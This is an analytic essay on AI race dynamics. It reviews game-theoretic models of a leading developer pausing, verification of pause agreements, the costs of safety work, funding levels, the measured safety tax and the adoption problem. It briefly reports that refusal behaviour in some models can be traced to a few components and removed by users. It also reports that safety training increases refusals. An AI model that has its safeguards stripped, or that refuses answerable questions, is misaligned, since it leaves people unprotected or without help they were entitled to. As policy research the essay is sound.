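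None of the experiments directly tests the objection about AI safety. A direct test would require a player with a lead who could protect everyone either by paying money or by giving up part of the lead. Both options would have to cost the player the same amount of cash, and rivals would need a chance to catch up.

Players also mostly decide for themselves, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and a president to voters. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came slightly closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Real rivals also have a shared history and expect to meet again, which can help or hinder cooperation. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) found that in 134 Honduran villages, some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into a lasting lack of it.

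Role-playing games include more of the politics. Since 2019, a group of academics has run *Intelligence Rising*, in which players use cards and dice to act out the future of AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that six years of these games supported the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. But the games have no comparison group, and players may race because they think that is the point of the game.

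## Mathematical models of one AI developer slowing down

Mathematical models can include a leader that can either spend money or give up its lead, which the experiments left out. Modelers decide what each developer wants and knows, then work out what it would do. In most of the models below, a leader can make AI safer on its own by letting its rivals catch up. How much safer depends heavily on the assumptions. In one economist's calculations, a pause by one developer alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, but with one assumption changed, the pause cuts it only from 99 to 94 percent.

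### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. This is a severe *safety tax*, the loss of performance, speed or revenue from making an AI system safer.

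Suppose two teams are equally capable and both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts to 0.79, it wins for certain and adds only 1 percentage point of risk. The other can then win by cutting to 0.78, and so on. If each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, neither has a reason to stop cutting before safety reaches zero.

A team with a lead can stop earlier. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

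s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and e is the enmity between teams, from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3. The second team would have to drop every precaution just to draw level, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that to losing. So the leader spends its whole lead on safety, and its AI still has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

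Better information makes this race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. The risk is 50 percent when neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the risk rises from 80 to 83 percent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that more competitors mean more risk. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same total across more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) has a negative expected value for them.

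In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. A real developer can slow down, watch its rival and then change its mind, which matters a great deal for restraint.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The danger depends on three things:

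- The *capability frontier* is the capability of the more advanced firm.
- The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that poses no danger, given what people know about safety. It rises at a steady speed, g, which is slower than full speed and doesn't depend on the firms.
- The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold, and rises as the frontier moves further above it.

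A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g and face no hazard, while firms that race climb further and further above it and face a rising hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising hazard by the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

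| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race, since neither would keep pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pace, since neither would keep racing whatever happened |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They don't need a treaty to help them slow down, because neither wants to. (They count only their own profits, so everyone else may still lose.)

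When the hazard is in the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if a firm paces while its rival races, the rival still progresses, and the firm gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, to avoid a smaller hazard. Each firm therefore makes whichever choice, pacing or racing, it expects the other to make.

When the hazard is high, a purely self-interested leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival is certain to race.

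In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up, giving up lead as it waits. Pausing works because only the most capable firm creates any hazard in this model, so the follower's progress adds none until it draws level. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader would have to pause for too long, so it races forever instead.

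In one worked case, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, its rival is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. The leader slows to half speed, and the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then slows too, both firms are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. A profit-maximising firm would refuse even this 1.5 percent loss, but a leader with some concern for other people might accept it.

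Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. A firm that cheats can develop at full speed during that delay and build a lead that lasts even after its rival responds. With the values in the table and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing collapses if the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time. Outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten the delay.

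This differs from the older result, that information makes a race more dangerous, because the older model gives teams no chance to respond to each other. In that model, knowing that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut safety. Firms that interact every day can also use the information to respond to a breach. AI developers can respond to each other in this way, so openness about capabilities is more likely to help them than to hurt.

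### Three equal laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in months and percentages. Three equally advanced laboratories start with an AI that can do the engineering work of building AI, and finish with one that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more protection.

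The three laboratories go faster than would be best for them as a group, for two reasons. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys what all three own, but each laboratory counts only its own loss. They also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

To compare these forces, Gan calculated how much safety another month of delay would have to bring before a laboratory accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. For one of N racing laboratories, the month must lower it by at least

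N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a laboratory values a payoff that comes a month later), κ is the effect of a head start on the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percent, about 8.3 percent in all. Under a common rule all the laboratories slow together, so nobody's odds change and nobody's loss goes uncounted. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by just 0.25 percent.

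| Case | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One laboratory cuts to 0.06% alone | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |

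The top row is an input to the model rather than a prediction. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50 percent on research. The model's contribution is the difference between that race and the other rows.

The laboratory still does research at a share of 0.06 percent. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 that share amounts to more computing power than the laboratory had in total at the start. The result leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, so it isn't a recommendation to wait nearly six years.

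When one laboratory almost stops on its own, it achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. The other two slow down slightly, because each now has a better chance of winning and a little less to gain from extra speed. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 61 percent instead of 57. One laboratory's restraint achieves less than the common rule mainly because each of the others was already responsible for a third of the danger. A milder cut does no better. If one laboratory alone goes down to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, whereas it would fall to 52 percent if all three did.

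### A leading country and its rival

In the laboratory model nobody starts with a lead, but in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) one country starts six months ahead of another, and the follower can learn from the leader's discoveries. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from those discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

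The reasoning is easiest to see if both countries' own research runs at a constant speed. Let u be the follower's borrowed progress divided by its own progress at the moment the leader stops. Then

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower borrows four units of progress for each one it makes itself, the ratio is about 2. A follower that borrowed nothing would catch up in the original six months. The six- and 12-month figures are again judgments from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from them to the 81 percent. If the follower depends more on its own research than this assumes, the leader has less time before the follower catches up.

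If the leader stops for the full 12 months and moves its research effort into safety, the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries paused for those 12 months, the risk would fall only slightly further, to 27 percent. After 12 months, the follower has caught up and the leader must restart or be overtaken. If both countries instead stayed paused for 24 months, the risk would fall to 7 percent.

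These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's AI from causing harm. If instead each country's development stays dangerous until that country finishes, the lone pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because it makes the leader's AI much safer but doesn't stop the follower from building its own. The follower's knowledge of safety then matters more than the length of the pause. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after the same pause would be 47 percent.

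Some ways of slowing the leader down make the world less safe. One is a monthly limit on risk, which forces the leader to slow whenever its own hazard gets too high. This limit cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent if we ignore the follower, but it raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing. Requiring researchers to use older AI models to help with their work also raises global risk, to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two dangerous programmes run at once. In terms of the restraint condition, leakage is above 100 percent.

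A country that keeps research at a slow, constant pace can lose its lead. Under the common rule for laboratories, which set research at 0.06 percent of computing power, this would happen after about 14 months. The best constant pace that preserves the lead uses 2.5 percent and leaves a risk of 57 percent.

### What the seven-month response window means

If both countries agree to pause, each must worry that the other will secretly restart. The *response window* is the time between a secret restart and the moment it is too late for the other country to respond. Gan calculated that the pause can hold only while this window is at least 6.89 months.

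The 32 percent threshold comes from invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent, because at that point the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating.

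A shorter window requires more intensive, and therefore more expensive, monitoring to reach that 32 percent in time. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, which is the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. When the window is 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs exactly 1.5.

The window shrinks even if both sides comply with the agreement, because their computing power grows during the pause and a secret project would advance faster each month. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the window falls below the critical length and the agreement no longer holds.

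The seven-month threshold therefore depends on the cost of monitoring. A window of 3.45 months would be enough if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would need 13.8 months if it cost twice as much, and they never have that long. Two countries with equal computing power, one of them six months behind and learning nothing from the other, start with a window of only 4.4 months.

This also limits how long a leader can pause alone in the hope that the follower will join it, because the follower keeps catching up. With these numbers, after about five months of waiting, the leader has a lead of less than seven months, which is too little for an agreement to hold.

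### Learning first, then catching up

A leader that plans to use up its lead must also decide how. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumed a 12-month lead and required that no level of capability be delayed by more than that. The leader could start by using this time to learn.

1. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing more capable.
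2. Its computing power quadruples in the meantime.
3. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late. This takes 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and safety research gets everything else.

The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 2 percent, but the laboratory serves no customers for 30 months, which few companies would survive. In a less strict version, the laboratory learns for 7.5 months, then gives 39 percent of its computing power to customers. The risk is then 8 percent, and the laboratory still loses about half the value of its services over the first two years. Both risk figures are optimistic because the model includes no rival to take those customers or cause a catastrophe of its own.

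In the basic scenario, learning is worth most at the start, when the AI is still fairly harmless and all the dangerous development lies ahead. Starting the pause later can become more attractive if stronger models make safety research more productive and old lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9. Starting then leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30, so the timing matters much less than pausing at all.

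The benefit of slower development depends on safety research working. Each step forward adds some danger, and so does each month spent with a dangerous system. Slower development adds months without removing any steps. If safety research produced nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the beginning would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would afterwards have more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. That reduction depends on rapid progress being no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which is doubtful.

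### Raising safety budgets without slowing

A developer can also shift computing power from serving customers to safety, without reducing capability research. This is the closest these models come to pure spending. If the leading country raises safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent in this way, global risk falls from 80 to 57 percent and the follower gains no ground. That is a little under half the reduction from the 12-month pause, which lowers risk to 29 percent.

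In the laboratory model, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent when all three laboratories raise their safety share to 25 percent. This reduction is slightly larger than the one a single laboratory achieves by almost stopping. But if all three also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Part of the gap arises because the laboratories respond to better safety by speeding up. Extra speed is now less dangerous, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the most they can, and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would reduce the risk to 63 percent at the old speed, but because the laboratories speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

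The limit on what a budget can do also results partly from an assumption. Gan assumed that half of safety learning needs time but no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has sharply diminishing returns to computing power. Under this formula, a laboratory that gave all its chips to safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast as one that gave 5 percent. If safety research is mainly short of chips, larger budgets would help more than this. The formula also leaves out talented researchers, who may be scarcer than time or chips.

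The leader's budget also doesn't protect against a follower that stays dangerous after the leader finishes. With such a follower, global risk rounds to 99 percent whether or not the leader spends more on safety. And because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers, we can't use it to determine whether a real company would give up that revenue.

### Why the models disagree about acting alone

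| Model | Who creates the danger | Where safety comes from | What one actor achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winning team | Each team gives up speed for it | As much safety as its lead allows |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The most capable firm | Steady progress that the firms don't control | No hazard until the rival catches up, and afterwards only if the rival paces |
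| Gan, on laboratories | All three laboratories | Time and research | Risk falls from 75% to 57% |
| Gan, on countries | Both countries | Time and research, with slower learning by the follower | Risk falls from 80% to 29%, or from 99% to 94% if the follower stays dangerous |
| Gan, on deadlines | One laboratory with no rival | Time and research | Risk falls from 75% to about 2% |

The models differ most in whether the actor that slows down has a lead and whether its rivals are also dangerous. A leader whose rivals are harmless until they catch up can protect everyone for a while by slowing down, but one of three equal laboratories can remove only its own share of the danger. Leads among American AI companies are short, so a single company that paused would probably be closer to the laboratory model. If the United States slowed all its companies at once, the country model would fit better.

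The main comparison holds under large changes in the inputs. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a common rule for laboratories still lowers it to 3.8 percent. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent. The comparison no longer holds if laboratories learn nothing from safety research. Gan found that even a common rule would not slow them in that case, because delay would only add months of danger.

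The benefit of acting alone is less stable. With the 36-month timetable, a lone pause by the leading country leaves a global risk of 49 percent instead of 29 percent, and the pause should begin in month 15 rather than immediately. Fear of losing the prize matters, but its share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on the level of risk and the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap when the risk is 75 percent and 69 percent when the risk is 25 percent. If Gan removes the uncounted hazard first, the contest explains only 39 and 20 percent of the gap, respectively.

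If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the laboratory model can't reproduce its own starting point, because the laboratories would spend more than 50 percent on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a very bad outcome, though not for exactly the same event. For someone who accepts those estimates, most of the percentages above don't apply, and impatience and the uncounted share of the hazard are together enough to explain the race without a contest for a prize.

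The models also assume that developers weigh risks consistently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard eventually makes racing unprofitable, so the firms stop. But players of the online AI race game were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. If executives behave like those players, a growing danger may not slow them down when the theory predicts it should.

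## Which AI safety work costs only money

Real safety work is more varied than in the economic models, which treat safety research as a single activity that uses computing power. A charity's grant to a university mathematician doesn't set any developer back in the race, but a developer that refuses to sell its best model may lose billions in revenue and perhaps its lead. The precedents for solo provision apply much better to the grant than to the refusal.

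### Four questions for sorting the work

Four questions help to separate work that a leader can simply buy from work that also costs it some of its position:

1. Does the work use up computing power, researchers or time that the payer needs for the race?
2. Does a rival gain from it?
3. Does it protect people if rivals do not adopt it?
4. Can more money make it go faster?

Safety work counts as pure spending if it takes little from the payer's effort in the race and gives rivals little advantage. Whether rivals must adopt the work affects how much protection the money buys, and whether money speeds up the work affects how soon the protection arrives. In the table, a government or charity pays for the pure spending, and a developer pays for everything else.

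| Work | Uses what the race needs? | Does a rival gain? | Protects people if rivals don't adopt it? | Does money speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure spending** | | | | |
| Published alignment and interpretability research | Very little | About as much as everyone else | Mostly no | Yes, up to a point |
| Government testing institutes | A little of developers' staff time | Hardly | Only by warning people | Yes |
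| Research on verifying agreements | Very little | Hardly | No, it needs an agreement | Yes |
| Defences against cyberattack and pandemics | Very little | It is safer too | Yes | Yes, though building takes time |
| **Mixed** | | | | |
| Protection of model weights | Engineers, and some speed | No, it loses a chance to steal | Partly, by preventing theft | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | Staff time, and some speed | Only if they cause delays or leak secrets | No | Partly |
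| Compute reserved for safety | Yes, when chips are scarce | Yes, if the leader slows or serves fewer customers | Only if others use the results | Only if more chips are for sale |
| **Restraint** | | | | |
| Withheld models | Revenue, and perhaps time | Yes | Only until a rival releases a similar model | No |

### Work that outsiders can buy

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. When researchers publish interpretability or alignment results, the funder's rivals can use them too.

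Safety research may even speed up the whole field. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained a model on people's rankings of different answers, a technique with roots in alignment research. People preferred this model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Such research still costs the funder only money if developers benefit about equally, because their relative positions don't change. But the money may buy less safety than the funder hoped if the research also leads to dangerous systems sooner.

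Government testing takes some of developers' staff time but little else they need for the race. The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and that evaluators in other countries use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. A test protects people only if somebody acts on the result, for example by fixing the model or delaying its release.

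It also helps if people can read the results. The American counterpart has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Secret findings may help the American government and the company whose model the center tested, but they are not a public good, because nobody else can read them.

Verification research is meant to produce ways to check what another country's chips are doing, ideally without exposing that country's secrets. It protects nobody until there is an agreement to check. But a leader has good reason to pay for the research and give the tools away, since the leader wants its rival's compliance to be easy to check.

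Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics are the closest match to the asteroid telescope. If a terrorist designs a virus with help from a careless company's AI, a laboratory that detects the virus early protects people even if the company changes nothing. Software repairs protect users in the same way, although a tool that finds weaknesses can help attackers who get hold of it first. These defences also remove some of the ways an AI system could do harm if its developers couldn't control it, but they don't solve the problem of controlling it.

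### Work that developers must do themselves

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Unlike most safety measures, protecting the weights preserves the developer's lead, so developers have a selfish reason to do it. It also reduces leakage, since a developer that holds back achieves little if someone steals its best model and carries on. But strict security takes up engineers' time and slows researchers who need access to the weights. Anthropic postponed its training run in November partly to work on security.

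Using outside evaluators also involves both spending money and giving up some advantage, for similar reasons. Amodei proposed giving them continuing access to training processes as well as finished models, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Outside evaluators take up employees' time and may find problems that delay a release. Anthropic evidently considers these drawbacks tolerable, since it accepted evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do so.

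Reserving compute for safety is the hardest case to classify, because what the developer loses depends on how the chips would otherwise be used. If they would have served customers, the developer loses revenue, and its rivals may gain customers. If they would have been used for capability research, the developer also loses time. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent if each laboratory gives 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent.

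OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to protect such a reserve. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

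The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it has 16 times as much after two years, and a fifth of the original amount is only 1.25 percent of the new total. To keep its safety effort in proportion, a developer has to promise a share of whatever computing power it has at any given time.

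Withholding a finished model is clearly restraint, but how much advantage the developer gives up depends on how much it matters to be first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these benefits sometimes outweigh those of going first. When they do, a developer could withhold a model for a few months and lose little lasting advantage. A developer that keeps using the withheld model for its own research gives up even less, but it also protects the public less, because the model is still running and helping to build its successor.

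### How much funders spend

The AI safety work that costs only money is inexpensive. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate implied by Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which equated £600 million with $800 million.

| Work | Budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year | $88 million a year |
| Addition to its funding, October 2026 | £120 million | $160 million |
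| Alignment Project, grants in its first round | Over £27 million | Over $36 million |
| US testing centre | | $10–15 million a year |
| UK biosecurity initiative | £165 million | $220 million |
| Two UK cyber defence programmes | £130 million | $173 million |

The October additions come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Britain may spread them over several years.

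Self-interest can be reason enough for Britain to fund its institute. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country one year's economic output, about £3 trillion. The institute's regular budget of £66 million is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 45,000 each year. An effect that small is plausible, though nobody can measure it.

The Alignment Project, which the institute leads, depends less on a single funder. Its funders include Canadian and Australian bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 the government expected to open a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme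 in 2026 is unlikely.

The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. Its budget is $10 million according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress; $11 million according to its parent agency, NIST (2026); and $15 million according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Even the highest figure is less than a tenth of what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2019. IFP estimated that the centre needs at least $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35A fighter, to do the tasks the government has given it.

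NIST asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28 million for 2027, even though the agency's overall request was less than half of what Congress had given it for 2026. As with the asteroid search, officials wanted the money partly for purposes unrelated to protecting everyone. NIST wanted the centre to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI, and in a March presentation NIST (2026) included tracking competition with China among the centre's main areas of work.

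Philanthropic funds are similar in size, with one possible exception. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. That October, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" but didn't say how much each would get. If 1 percent went to resilience, that $250 million would be nearly three times the British institute's regular annual budget.

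Developers' own spending is harder to establish. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean 5 percent or 40. The 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of actual spending. One of the few recent figures is for a gift. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Providing the credits probably costs the companies less than that, since their prices normally include a profit, but it uses chips that could have served paying customers.

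These sums are tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned around $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, according to a February count by Bloomberg. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on the filing for its share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even if Anthropic spread the leases evenly over ten years, it would pay nearly 500 times the British institute's regular annual budget each year.

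Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. A company that rich could pay for every item in the budget table without slowing down. If lack of money were the only obstacle, there would already be much more work in the pure-spending group.

### Measuring the safety tax

A developer's safety work may also make its product worse. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this alignment tax, or safety tax, as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training.

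In recent measurements with small models, safety training mostly reduced performance only slightly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gave extra safety training to four chat models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights and compared their scores on five standard tests before and after. Four of the tests cover general knowledge, science and common sense, and the fifth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods.

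| Model | Average change on the four general tests | Largest fall on any of the four | Change on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −1.38 points | −2.25 | +9.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.32 | −3.67 | +14.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.89 | −3.15 | +13.78 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.34 | −1.18 | +11.75 |

Whether these models lost capability depends on how we count TruthfulQA. If we count truthfulness as part of a good product, all four models improved, by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 points across the five tests. If we count TruthfulQA as a safety test, three of the four became slightly less capable. Customers probably want an AI that repeats fewer falsehoods, so at least part of the gain should count as an improvement to the product.

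Safety training can also make a model refuse questions that it could answer well. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge, including sensitive questions. When the models did answer sensitive questions, their accuracy score averaged about 0.48 without alignment training and 0.66 after the full training. The same training also teaches models to follow instructions, which may account for much of the rise. Refusals also became more common with training, and a test that scores only the answers a model gives would miss them. Larger models did not clearly lose more or less performance than smaller ones, and the way developers trained them seemed to matter more.

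The results are less favourable for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained one such model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also weakened its general abilities more. Other researchers have reduced this loss, for instance by merging models, but according to the survey a slight loss remains.

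The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. That is too strong, since Llama-3-8B improved slightly on the general tests even when TruthfulQA is excluded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

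Small changes on these tests don't show that a frontier developer would lose little by making its models safer. Frontier models are far larger than the four in the table, and customers use them for tasks that take hours or days. More importantly, the tests measure only performance. Askell and colleagues also counted the time and money that responsible development takes, the revenue from products a company decides not to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage. A safety method could leave every test score unchanged but delay a model by two months, which would matter much more to a company with a three-month lead than losing a point or two on a test.

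### The adoption problem

One funder can pay to discover a safety method for the whole world, but the method works only where developers use it. In Barrett's terms, discovery is a single best effort, while adoption is closer to the weakest-link class. Similarly, one charity could pay to develop the polio vaccine, but the vaccine didn't protect children in places where nobody administered it.

To illustrate how much one holdout can matter, suppose five developers each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new method lowers that chance to 1 percent.

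| Who uses the method | Chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% |
| Four of the five | 8% |
| All five | 5% |

If one developer refuses to adopt the method, most of the benefit remains as long as that developer is no more dangerous than the others were. But the one that refuses may well be the least careful. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is 20 percent, the total chance falls only from 32 to 23 percent when the other four adopt the method, and even a better method for those four could not bring it below 20 percent.

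Developers have some reason to adopt alignment methods even without pressure, because customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions or deletes their files. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice, and much weaker for a fault that would appear only once, in a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to a model's abilities. Its own technique adds artificially written text to the pretraining data, so it needs no new algorithm, and it appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A funder who wants wide adoption should therefore pay for work that makes methods easier to add and less damaging to abilities, as well as for discovering new ones. A method that removes half the danger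 without weakening or delaying models may protect the world better than one that removes nine-tenths of it but delays every model by a month.

Funders can also pay for adoption directly, with free software or engineers who help a developer install it. But a government can't easily do this for a hostile country's secret project, and someone who downloads a model can undo its safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that researchers have traced refusals in some models to a few components. If refusal is that separate from a model's other abilities, a determined user may be able to remove it without losing them.

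Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics avoid most of this problem because they don't need the cooperation of the developer that created the danger. A funder who expects little cooperation from rivals should therefore favour these defences over a similarly promising alignment method, even though they address fewer of the risks.

### Can money replace time?

A rich leader could protect everyone without slowing down if it could spend enough to finish the necessary safety research before dangerous systems arrived. The objection to the argument from precedent would then be much weaker, at least for developers that adopted the results. There is some reason to hope for this, because more money pays for more researchers and chips, and increasingly for AI agents that can do some of the research.

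Public spending is also so low that nobody has tested the limits of what money can do. The British institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff on £66 million a year. The Alignment Project gave its first grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. Ten times as many projects would probably add more than a tenth of the safety that a proportional increase would add, though perhaps not all of it.

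The contrary view is that some safety work needs both strong models and months of study. Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive much. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

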